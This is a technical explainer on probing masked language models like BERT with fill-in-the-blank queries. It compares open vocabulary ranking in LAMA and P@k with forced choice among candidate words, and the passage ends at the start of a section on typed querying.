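# Probing masked language models with fill-in-the-blank predictions and forced-choice word ranks

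## How a masked language model fills a blank

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018; RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later models of the same kind. These models learn to fill blanks, so a researcher can test what else they have learned by hiding a word in a sentence and reading the predictions. For example, a researcher can check whether BERT predicts "Paris" for "The capital of France is [MASK]."

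The test has two main forms. An *open query* allows any entry in the model's vocabulary to fill the blank, while a *forced choice* allows only words from the tester's list, called the *candidate set*. The same model can do well in one form and poorly in the other, and researchers disagree about how much either result shows.

### From sentence to scores

A program called the tokenizer first splits the sentence into *tokens*, the units the model processes, which can be common words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The model can read and predict only the tokens on a fixed list, its *vocabulary*, which has about 30,000 entries in BERT and about 50,000 in RoBERTa. The tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens, which complicates the test. The query about France becomes seven tokens: The, capital, of, France, is, [MASK], and the full stop. BERT's software adds a marker at the start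 and another at the end. [MASK] is also in the vocabulary, and its place in the sentence is called the *masked position*.

Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. Twelve layers revise these vectors one after another. At every layer, each position takes in information from all the others, left and right. The vector at the masked position starts out the same for any blank in that place, but it comes to reflect "capital" and "France" as it takes in this information. A *causal language model*, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts each token only from the text before it.

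The difference matters even for this query, where only a full stop follows the blank. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, put a full stop after every blank to make BERT more likely to predict a single closing word instead of the start of a phrase. Without it, "The capital of France is" could just as well continue with "a" or "the".

After the last layer, the model's output layer takes the vector at the masked position and compares it with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. In essence it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and adds a constant. That yields one score per entry, so about 30,000 scores for one blank. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

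$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{s(v)}}$$

Here s(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall.

### The arithmetic on an invented example

Suppose the vocabulary had just five tokens, and the model gave them the scores below. All the numbers are invented.

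| Token | Score s | e^s | Probability | Log-probability | Rank in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 403.4 | 0.829 | −0.19 | 1 |
| Lyon | 4 | 54.6 | 0.112 | −2.19 | 2 |
| here | 3 | 20.1 | 0.041 | −3.19 | 3 |
| London | 2 | 7.4 | 0.015 | −4.19 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | −6.19 | 5 |

The third column adds up to 486.5, so the probability of "Paris" is 403.4 / 486.5 = 0.829. Its *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of that number, −0.19. A log-probability of 0 would mean certainty, and more negative values mean the word is less likely. A word's *rank* is its place in the list of words sorted from most to least probable, and the *top-k predictions* are the first k words in that list. The top-2 predictions here are "Paris" and "Lyon".

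"London" ranks fourth in the whole vocabulary, but second if the tester compares only "Paris" and "London", because "here" and "Lyon" are then excluded. A rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which words were compared. The ratio between two words' probabilities doesn't depend on which other words are included, because both probabilities have the same denominator and it cancels. "Paris" is 403.4 / 7.4, or about 55, times as probable as "London" in both cases. In log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the gap is −0.19 − (−4.19) = 4, which is the difference between the two words' scores.

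### Why the test needs no further training

BERT learned to produce these scores by filling in blanks billions of times. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe how the training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, then replaces 80% of those with [MASK], swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token in every case. The program doesn't mask all the chosen tokens because people later use the model on ordinary text, which contains no [MASK]. The penalty for each prediction is the negative log-probability of the original token. With the invented numbers above, it is 0.19 if the text had "Paris" and 4.19 if it had "London". Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties, and BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia.

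A test sentence with one blank looks much like a training item, and the model already has the output layer needed to fill it, so the tester doesn't have to add anything. Other methods train the model further on sample questions, or train a small classifier on its vectors, so a good score may partly reflect the extra training. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of tests of factual knowledge, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) found that most methods use the original training task on an unchanged model. They warn that further training risks overlap between the training and test data.

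Still, the penalty depends on which word appeared in the text, whether or not the sentence was true, and "Paris" scores well because that is the word writers used.

### Masked models in 2026

The big chat models are mostly causal, but masked models are still used to process a lot of text with little compute, such as in search, filtering training data and scoring other models' answers. ModernBERT, from 2024, borrowed design improvements from causal models. It reads up to 8,192 tokens at once and, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), was the first masked model to beat DeBERTaV3-base, from 2021, on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. It has since become the usual starting point for single-language models, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), and its multilingual relative mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages. The Ettin project trained masked and causal models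 of matching shape on the same data. According to *NeoMME* (2026), the masked models were better at classification and retrieval, and the causal models were better at generating text.

Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained masked models on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. Scores on practical tasks levelled off after one or two trillion, but the loss on masked words kept falling. A model can therefore keep getting better at filling blanks without improving at the tasks people use it for. The UltraBERT model, which leads on both classification and retrieval, has separate output layers for text with 5% and 50% of tokens masked, so a tester would have to choose which layer to read.

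A *masked diffusion language model* uses masked prediction to generate text, starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. BERT's training masks a fixed 15% of the text, but these models train with a share drawn at random for each text, anywhere from none to all of it (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters, several hundred times the size of the larger original BERT. These models can also take fill-in-the-blank tests, but the number of masks in the prompt can strongly affect the answer. Partly for that reason, the experiments in *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) use only single-token answers.

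### The cloze procedure

Psychologists and teachers used fill-in-the-blank tests long before language models existed. In 1897, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured intellectual ability using passages with missing words and syllables (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026, *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*). Wilson L. Taylor, who wanted a better measure of how readable a text is, introduced the name "cloze" in 1953. His *cloze procedure* deletes words at regular intervals, such as every fifth word, and counts how many of them readers restore exactly. "Cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the way people mentally complete a familiar shape that has a gap in it. One of Taylor's examples was "Chickens cackle and ___ quack" (quoted in McKamey, 2006, *Getting Closure on Cloze*). Devlin and colleagues name Taylor's task as the inspiration for BERT's training.

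Taylor distinguished the cloze procedure from the ordinary sentence-completion test, in which the examiner removes a particular word because it carries a particular piece of information. (Matuschak quotes the passage in the reading notes *Taylor, W. L. (1953). "Cloze Procedure"*.) By that standard, BERT's training is close to real cloze because it selects 15% of tokens at random, while "The capital of France is [MASK]." is a sentence-completion question. Random deletion can remove any word in a text, including many that grammar alone is enough to restore. A deliberately chosen blank measures what its author meant to test, and perhaps other things too.

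In *Assessing Readability by Filling Cloze Items with Transformers*, Olney gave T5, a model that learns to restore missing stretches of text, a test close to Taylor's original. Over 32 passages with every fifth word blanked out, T5's scores correlated with those of human readers at 0.86. On two other collections, T5's scores correlated at only 0.19 and 0.33 with the difficulty levels that experts had assigned to the texts.

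### A share of people and a model's probability

Researchers who study how people process language use the procedure differently. They take one blank, usually at the end of a sentence, and ask many people for a word. The share who supply a given word is its *cloze probability*. If 40 people in 100 write "spring" after "In the winter and", the cloze probability of "spring" is 0.40. A softmax also produces a number between 0 and 1 for a word in a context, but that number isn't a share of people's answers.

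A word's share is the percentage of people who fill the blank with it. Each person normally gives only one answer, so the share can differ from the probability each person would assign to the word. Imagine 100 people who all lean 60 to 40 towards "spring" over "summer". If each writes down the likelier word, "spring" gets a share of 100%. If each answers at random in proportion to the lean, it gets about 60%. Smith and Levy (2011) point out in *Cloze but no cigar* that it is unclear which of these people do. They collected continuations of 300 sentence openings from 134 students and compared them with a trillion words of web text. After "In the winter and", 40% of the students wrote "spring" and 32% wrote "summer", while the web figures were 66% and 4.2%. The students' answers were generally more spread out than the text, and favoured familiar words and words that the opening brings to mind.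 Training moves a model's predictions towards the frequencies in text.

A model's softmax also gives finer-grained probabilities than human answers do. The reading studies that Nair and Oh (2026) analyse in *Clozing the Gap* had about 40 to 90 answers per blank, so a suitable word that nobody wrote gets a share of zero, which has no logarithm. A softmax distinguishes a word with a probability of one in ten thousand from a word with a probability of one in a million.

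In *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) compared human answers to 3,085 sentences, with at least 100 answers each, with the probabilities that RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of causal models, gave those answers. Most of the models underestimated the human answers by several orders of magnitude. A model's top words can still overlap considerably with people's most common answers. For a sentence about a man who hated bees and feared encountering a ___, people most often wrote hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp, and RoBERTa's top five were swarm, bee, hive, sting and spider.

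A larger model narrows the gap but does not close it. In Jacobs and Grobol (2026), *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters gave a probability of around 0.25 to words that three in four people had supplied. Most of the human answers still got too little probability when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities over those answers alone, so the gap is not just a result of the softmax spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Ettinger uses human answers as the best available standard for which word to expect in a context, but notes that the two kinds of probability are not directly comparable. It seems sensible to use people's answers this way, to identify expected words rather than to set target probabilities.

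### Three readings of one blank

Testers measure predictions at a masked position in three ways, and Ettinger's study of BERT has an example of each. One is to check how often the *top-k list* contains the expected word. Ettinger did this with a set of 34 items in which a short story sets up the final word. In one, a man complains that a woman's kisses leave red colour on his face and asks her to stop wearing "that [MASK]"; people say "lipstick". For the larger BERT, the expected word came first in 35% of items and was in the top five in 53%. For the smaller one, the figures were 24% and 53%. This score is called *precision at k*, or P@k, and LAMA, the most prominent set of factual blanks, also uses it.

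The same item can be used as a forced choice, which compares only a few named candidates, such as "lipstick", "mascara" and "bracelet", to find the one the model ranks highest. BERT could generally distinguish good completions from bad ones in this way, though less sharply than people do. The method also works for sentences where a top-k list is useless. Thousands of words can truthfully follow "A robin is not a", so there is no expected answer, but one can still check whether "tree" ranks above "bird". BERT did not generally handle "not" correctly on items like this. Schools have long used an equivalent, the multiple-choice cloze test. Špetla and Foltýnek cite an old observation that it is easier than the open kind, probably because it tests only whether people can recognise a word, not whether they can produce it.

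The remaining measure is *the change in one word's probability between two contexts*. "Served" fits after "which customer the waitress had" but not after "which waitress the customer had". Both contexts contain the same words, so a model that relies only on which words tend to appear together should give "served" about the same probability in each. When the roles are switched, the share of people who supply the fitting word falls by 0.23 on average. BERT's probabilities also generally moved in the right direction, but again by less. A word's probability can rise a lot without bringing the word near the top of the ranking. For example, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold increase, but the top-5 list would look the same.

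## The case for ranking the whole vocabulary

A *knowledge base* such as Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Building one from text usually takes a chain of programs that find the names in a sentence, work out which person or place each name refers to, and extract the relation between them. Early mistakes carry through to the end. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* how much of this work an ordinary language model could already do. A user would type "Dante was born in [MASK]" and take the object from the model's predictions, without a fixed list of relations or labelled examples.

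Petroni and colleagues say a model knows the fact about Dante if it can predict "Florence" in a sentence that expresses the fact. They measure this by how high the model ranks "Florence" against all the other words, and they credit a model with more factual knowledge when it ranks more of the right answers near the top. Their definition does not specify how the model arrives at its predictions, and they acknowledge that BERT may simply have learned which places tend to appear near which names.

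### How LAMA works

Petroni and colleagues built the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test on this definition. It takes facts from four sources. The largest, T-REx, consists of Wikidata triples that a program matched with sentences in Wikipedia, and LAMA uses 41 of its relations with at most 1,000 facts each. Google-RE holds facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses three of its relations: place of birth, date of birth and place of death. ConceptNet supplies commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly. The last source is SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, from which they picked 305 that make sense without the accompanying passage.

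Each fact then becomes a sentence with one blank. T-REx and Google-RE facts use one *template* per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", and a program puts the subject in the first slot and [MASK] in the second. ConceptNet grew out of a collection of everyday sentences, so its facts use an existing sentence that contains both subject and object, with the object masked. The SQuAD questions were reworded by hand, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___." The blank never stands for the relation, because most relations can be worded in many ways and there would be no single right answer to check.

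LAMA keeps only facts whose answer is a single token. Predicting several tokens requires choosing a search procedure and settings such as a correction for length, and Petroni and colleagues did not want those choices to affect the score. The rule excludes many facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) found that 47% of the answers in a random sample of about four million Wikidata facts had more than one token.

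The next problem was that the models had different vocabularies. LAMA's first study compared six models, including two versions of BERT and two of ELMo. ELMo's vocabulary has about 800,000 tokens, far more than BERT's, which makes it harder for the right answer to rank first. Every model therefore ranks only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies share. LAMA still works as an open query, even though it is strictly a choice from a list, because the list is the same for every question and gives no hint about any particular answer.

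Before ranking, the program also deletes other answers listed as true in the data. Suppose the expected answer to "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with [MASK]" is "Uganda", and a model ranks "India" first and "Uganda" second. If the data also list "India", the program removes it and "Uganda" moves up to first. True answers missing from the data are not removed, so they can still lower the expected answer's rank.

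The score is P@k. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, write it out as

$$P@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{R \in D}\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \mathbb{1}[\,y \in V_k(x)\,]$$

D is the set of relations, R is the set of test items for one relation, x is a query, y is its expected answer and V_k(x) is the model's top-k list. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 otherwise. The formula averages within each relation and then across relations, so small relations count as much as large ones. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 items right for one relation and 140 of 200 for another, its score is the average of 30% and 70%, or 50%, although it got 37% of all the items right.

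### What BERT scored

These are the P@1 scores, in percent, for the two BERT models and two comparison methods.

| Source | Facts | Frequent answers | Relation extraction with oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
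| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The "frequent answers" method ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer in the test data. Its score is the highest any model could get by giving one fixed answer per relation.

Petroni and colleagues gave the relation extractor, a program trained to pull triples out of text, the sentences that state the test facts. An oracle also matched up the names, so the extractor got credit whenever it found a relation of the right type in the sentence, even with the wrong subject or object. Without the oracle, it scored 6.1 on T-REx. BERT-large, without being given those sentences, came within 1.5 points of the oracle-assisted extractor on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE. Access to more text did not seem to explain BERT's results,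 since the extractor improved little when given about 100 million more words.

The overall T-REx score of 32.3 averages very different results. BERT-large scores 74.5 on the two one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of", where a fixed answer is almost useless. This is the best evidence in the table that it retrieves particular facts. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries share a border, it scores 24.3, only slightly better than the fixed answer's 22.0. On dates of birth, it scores 1.4, below the fixed answer's 1.9.

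### One template as a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues noticed that changing the template improved results for some relations and worsened them for others. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains. They argued by analogy with knowledge bases. If a database stores a relation as "works-for" and a user queries "is-working-for", the user gets nothing back, even though the facts are in the database. Similarly, a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another.

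Adolphs and colleagues gave BERT-large the query "Rodmarton is a [MASK]". Rodmarton is a village in south-west England, but the model's top predictions were "farmer" (3.9%) and "businessman" (2.5%). When they put an unrelated sentence before the query, stating that an airport is an airport, the top two became "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). They take this as proof that BERT knew what kind of thing Rodmarton is. It is at least good evidence that the original query was unclear, though the mention of an airport may have steered the model towards kinds of place. Putting "Nantmor is a village." before the query raised "village" to 75.5%, but this is less impressive because the example contains the answer.

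Better queries improve the overall score too. Ten example sentences, chosen for their similar subjects, raised BERT-large's score on T-REx from 32.5 to 44.8. Other researchers searched for better templates automatically, tuning them on about a thousand further facts per relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared the results for BERT-base. Hand-written templates scored 31.1, and templates from text mining and paraphrasing scored 34.1. AutoPrompt, which looks for any string of tokens that works, scored 42.2; its template for citizenship ends in "badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]". Zhong and colleagues' method, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words with tuned vectors, scored 48.6.

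Some of BERT-base's rise to 48.6% must come from the tuning data, so the score doesn't establish that the model already knew at least that share of the facts. Treating it as a lower bound assumes that a model can know a fact and still answer wrongly, which the Rodmarton example supports, and that a right answer shows knowledge. The second assumption is weak. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the tuning facts alone, without a language model, and it got 24.6% of the LAMA facts right. It got 62% for manufacturers, since names like Chevrolet Impala include the maker. They then tuned templates for a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and still got some correct answers.

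Hand-written templates avoid this problem because nobody tuned them on other facts. But the model can still guess, for example by giving an Italian birthplace to anyone with an Italian-sounding name. Adolphs and colleagues suspect this happened in Google-RE, where their example sentences lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5 to 7.0. The lower-bound argument seems most convincing for capitals, where guessing a common answer hardly ever works. The hand-written template for capitals also beat all the alternatives that Zhong and colleagues tested.

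### What a larger k adds and hides

P@1 treats every wrong first guess alike. For Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace, BERT-large gave "Rome" and the expected answer, "Florence", the same log-probability to one decimal place (−1.8, or about 17% each). "Rome" ranked first, so the item counts as a failure, just as it would if "Florence" had ranked ten-thousandth. For Joe Cocker's record label, the expected answer, "Capitol", ranked fourth, after "EMI", "BMG" and "Universal". Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's wrong answers were usually of the right type, like the city and record labels in these examples.

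With a larger k, such near misses count as correct. BERT ranked the expected T-REx answer in the top ten about 60% of the time and in the top hundred about 80%. On the SQuAD questions, BERT-large trailed DrQA, a trained system that searches Wikipedia for answers, by 17.4 to 37.5 at P@1, but only by 57.1 to 63.5 at P@10. Petroni and colleagues point out that another program might be able to use an answer that ranks fairly high but not first.

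A larger k also helps when a blank has several good answers. For "Birds have [MASK]", BERT-large's top three predictions were "wings", "nests" and "feathers". The answer in ConceptNet was "feathers", but "wings" is just as true.

Comparing two values of k can also show what kind of failure has occurred. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) scrambled the words of sentences in five languages and had two multilingual masked models predict a hidden word. They reported top-5 results because top-1 accuracy can miss partial knowledge. When the sentences were fully scrambled, top-1 accuracy fell almost to zero and the right word was rarely in the top five either, so few of the errors were near misses.

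But a large k can also make a weak result look strong. Veseli and colleagues count about 150 different answers per T-REx relation on average. A model that recognised only the type of answer wanted would put those 150 candidates at the top of its list in random order. The right answer would then be in the top 100 two times in three, but in the top 10 only one time in fifteen. BERT's 60% at k = 10 is therefore much more informative than its 80% at k = 100.

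P@k also leaves out anything ranked below the cut-off. Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026), in *The Maskability Index*, avoid this by recording how far down the list the expected tokens are. When told that someone works as a waitress and asked how others see that person, T5 answered "caring". The reference answers "tired" and "exhausted" both seem reasonable, but they were 1,136 and 1,672 places down the list. The measure averages the positions of an answer's tokens, so one low-ranked token can dominate the result. The three tokens of "to earn money" had positions 1, 53 and 1, which average 18.3.

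### Which answers does the model accept?

A top-10 list always contains ten words, however many of them are true. If a country has one official language, at least nine of the ten languages on its list are wrong, but P@10 is still perfect if the list includes the right one. In information retrieval, "precision at k" normally means the share of the k results that are correct. LAMA's version ignores the wrong results, so it doesn't show where a model's true answers stop and its false ones begin.

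*Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (2023) compares five rules for choosing which of a model's ranked answers to accept. The researchers tested BERT on seven LAMA relations that can have several answers, such as a country's neighbours or the instruments a musician plays. For each subject, BERT produced a ranked list of words, the researchers removed those of the wrong type, and each rule selected some of the rest. They scored the selections from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of selected answers that are true with the share of true answers that were selected.

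| Rule for accepting answers | F1 |
|---|---|
| Accept the first k words | 49.5 |
| Accept words above a set probability | 47.4 |
| Ask BERT how many answers there are, and accept that many | 35.1 |
| Accept words from the top until their probabilities add up to a set total | 34.4 |
| Ask BERT whether each answer is true | 8.0 |
| Best possible cut-off, chosen with the answers known | 61.3 |

BERT's predictions were little help in deciding which of its answers to accept. Given "Italy borders a total of [MASK] countries" and similar sentences, it almost always predicted a number above ten, although the true average for each relation was ten or lower. When the researchers asked whether Italy and France share a border, and likewise for every other candidate, BERT nearly always ranked "yes" above "no". Even the best possible cut-off scored only 61.3, partly because some false answers ranked above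 true ones and partly because about 28% of the true answers were missing from the lists.

A probability threshold filters out wrong answers well for some relations and badly for others, even when P@1 is about the same. *Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) lets the model decline to answer when its confidence is low, whereas LAMA requires an answer to every item. BERT-base correctly predicted 62% of capitals and 65% of the languages that people used. Its most confident predictions of capitals were correct, including Colombo for Sri Lanka and Seoul for South Korea. Its most confident predictions of languages included errors, such as Latin for Adrianus Valerius, who used Dutch, and Arabic for Muhammad Ali.

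Veseli and colleagues wanted to add facts to Wikidata, where errors are a serious problem, so they measured how many facts BERT could supply at 90% precision. They sorted its predictions for each relation by probability, accepted them from the top, and stopped when fewer than 90% were right. On LAMA's T-REx facts, this recovered 86% of product manufacturers and 81% of the facts about what a city is the capital of. But it recovered less than 1% of the facts for 22 of the 41 relations, and none for 14 of those, which the 60% figure for top-ten lists doesn't show.

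### Why let every word compete?

The main advantage of an open query is still that the tester doesn't supply the answer. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time with four options, but almost never with 21,000 tokens. Real guessing isn't random, as the 22% for frequent answers shows, but the model at least has to produce the word itself.

Open queries also reveal mistakes that the tester did not think of. Among BERT-base's hundred most confident answers about where people died, Yoshikawa and Okazaki found "infancy" four times and "office" three times. Both are good ways to finish "died in", so a tester who offered only city names would not have learned that the template is ambiguous. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in [MASK]", BERT-large's top five included February and December as well as Manila and the Philippines, and for "Albert Einstein is a [MASK] citizen", BERT predicted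 "local".

Such errors can suggest a remedy. Among BERT's wrong answers, Veseli and colleagues found countries in place of cities, countries in place of nationalities, and answers to ambiguously worded prompts. Automatically generated templates then raised the share of citizenship facts available at 90% precision from zero to 15% on their own larger dataset. Other errors reveal a bias toward a few answers. BERT-base got 2,498 birthplaces wrong in Google-RE, and three tokens made up more than half of those wrong answers. A forced-choice test would reveal this only if the tester happened to list those three places.

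Researchers can also put an open query to a model when nobody has recorded the right answer. Veseli and colleagues had a further-trained BERT propose native languages for people whose Wikidata entries had none, and kept only its confident predictions. Human judges rated 82% of a sample of 50 predictions as true or plausible, but found direct evidence for only 48% of the sample. The team estimated that this one relation could yield about 5.5 million correct entries, though the sample was small.

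When any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. It has to infer the type and form of answer the tester wants, and LAMA counts "Labour" as wrong where the data have "Labor". *Typed querying*, which Youssef and colleagues describe in their survey, is a compromise that ranks all the words of the right type, such as all countries, and excludes the rest.

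### LAMA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have reused LAMA's design widely. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) lists versions for biomedicine and law, and a translated one, mLAMA. Recent papers on factual knowledge still cite LAMA as the starting point, but several no longer rank the whole vocabulary. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses BEAR instead, because LAMA can't handle answers of more than one token and doesn't work with causal models such as GPT. In BEAR, a 2024 test, the model scores a full sentence for each answer on a list. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) credits LAMA with pioneering the field but also tests with BEAR. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses sets of hard and random candidates to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues.

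*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) also uses LAMA's facts, but to test causal rather than masked models. The test is closed-book, with no supporting text, and is for models that are meant not to memorise facts. A standard three-billion-parameter Llama model got 40.3% right, while a matching model trained on anonymised text got 3.8%.

Open ranking is still used mainly in smaller diagnostic studies, including those by Feldman and colleagues and by Pouramini and Afsharizadeh. *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining* (Bai, 2026) used 50 fill-in-the-blank questions to compare three ways of masking text when training very small Chinese models. The best model answered 11 correctly and the other two answered 8 each. A three-question gap is too small to establish which masking method helps models learn more facts.

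## The case for choosing among named candidates

To give the expected answer to the open query "Dante was born in [MASK]", a model has to identify that the blank calls for a city and then pick the right one. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, argue that only picking the city tests knowledge of the fact. With the template "[X] was born in [MASK]", they found that the English BERT predicted cities, but mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, predicted years. "Dante was born in 1265" is grammatical and true, so a year in the blank reveals little about whether mBERT can identify Dante's birthplace. They therefore compare only the cities and ignore every other word.

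Grammar can also affect an open query. LAMA has one template per relation, but the French word for "in" differs between Cyprus (*à Chypre*), Mexico (*au Mexique*) and India (*en Inde*). A template with "en" before the blank favours India over Mexico, regardless of the facts the model encodes. Kassner and colleagues expect that restricting the answers to a list of countries will reduce such errors. It can't remove them all, because "en" still suits some countries on the list better than others.

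Better templates improved the results of open queries only slightly. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated templates for three languages and reworded them to draw out the right type of answer. P@1 rose from 18.1% to 20.9% in German, from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi and from 0.4% to 0.7% in Japanese.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested separately whether a model recognises the type of answer wanted and whether it picks the right answer of that type. Before each LAMA query they put ten example facts about other subjects, such as Obama's birthplace before a question about Steve Jobs's, and made sure that no example contained the answer. BERT-large's P@1 on T-REx rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then checked the right answer's rank among words of the same type, such as cities. That rank improved for 33% of the queries, worsened for 31% and stayed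 the same for the rest. The examples helped BERT-large recognise the type of answer, but not which answer of that type was right. For queries about employers, the share of predictions that were businesses rose by 99 percentage points, while the share of right answers rose by only 12.

This is good evidence for Kassner and colleagues' view. The open-query score rose by six points, even though BERT-large became no better at choosing among answers of the right type. A tester who wants to measure that choice has good reason to supply the list of candidates.

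Open and forced-choice scores can also diverge after further training. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning lowered a causal model's open-ended accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed, and the first token of the right answer stayed near the top of its predictions. Someone who saw only the open-ended scores might conclude that the model had forgotten nearly a third of the facts it used to know.

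### The restriction formula

To get probabilities that add up to 1 within a candidate set, the tester divides each candidate's probability by the total for the set:

$$p_C(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C} p(c')}$$

Here C is the candidate set, c is one of its words, and p(c) is the probability of c when the whole vocabulary competes.

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, a set of reasoning tests for masked models, get the same result by changing the scores before the softmax. They add minus infinity to the score of every token that isn't a candidate. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, those tokens get zero probability, and the candidates' probabilities sum to 1. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses the same calculation with the letters A to D as candidates, and a masked model fills the blank in "Among A, B, C, D, the answer is [MASK]."

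Restriction keeps the candidates in the same order and, as with the softmax, leaves the ratio between any two of their probabilities unchanged. But it discards the set's total probability. If a model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, they have 67% and 33% after restriction. They would have the same restricted figures if the model had given them six in a million and three in a million, even though other words would then have held almost all the probability. Testers could avoid this loss by reporting the set's total probability next to the restricted figures.

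Sometimes a tester mainly wants to know which of a few words a model ranks highest. One of Talmor and colleagues' tests measures whether a model can tell how often something is true, as in "Cats [MASK] drink coffee", with "always", "sometimes" and "never" as candidates. "Don't" or "can't" would fill the blank just as well as "never". A model that preferred them would score worse on an open query, but the forced choice compares only the three candidates.

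### One question with different candidate lists

One of LAMA's questions about countries of origin shows how much the list of candidates can matter. The query is "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", and the expected answer is "Philippines". The table below shows the top five log-probabilities that Petroni and colleagues report for BERT-large. The other columns are calculated from them.

| Word | Log-probability | Probability among all words | Only Philippines and Argentina allowed | Manila also allowed |
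|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manila | −3.2 | 4.1% | – | 47% |
| Philippines | −3.6 | 2.7% | 60% | 32% |
| February | −3.7 | 2.5% | – | – |
| December | −3.8 | 2.2% | – | – |
| Argentina | −4.0 | 1.8% | 40% | 21% |

BERT-large gets the item wrong in the open query because "Manila" ranks first. If the tester allows only countries, the same predictions give the right answer, because "Philippines" ranks above "Argentina" and every country missing from the table ranks below "Argentina" in the whole vocabulary.

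The forced choice seems fairer here because Manila is in the Philippines, but nothing in the sentence shows that the missing word should be a country. Still, the 60% is easy to misread. Allowing only two countries raises the probability of "Philippines" from 2.7% to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.018), or about 60%, but it was already about one and a half times as probable as "Argentina". The two words together had less than 5% of the original probability, and the formula discards the rest. With every country on the list, "Philippines" would still rank first, but its share would be below 60%.

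Other examples from Petroni and colleagues suggest that restricting the model to a list of candidates removes errors of type and form, but not confusion between things of the same type. For the position that the footballer Patrick Oboya plays, BERT-large ranked "centre" and "center" above the expected "midfielder". On a list of football positions, "midfielder" would come first, narrowly ahead of "forward". But for the developer of JDK, a toolkit for Java programmers, the model's top three were IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and the expected answer, Oracle, wasn't in its top five. A list of companies wouldn't fix this error. A list of languages wouldn't fix the one for the Swedish king Carl III either, since BERT-large ranked German, Latin, French, English and Spanish above Swedish.

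### Typed querying

In Kassner and colleagues' version of typed querying, the candidates for a relation are all the answers the data contain for it, so the candidates for birthplace are all the birthplaces in LAMA. The tester doesn't need to write distractors or classify words by hand.

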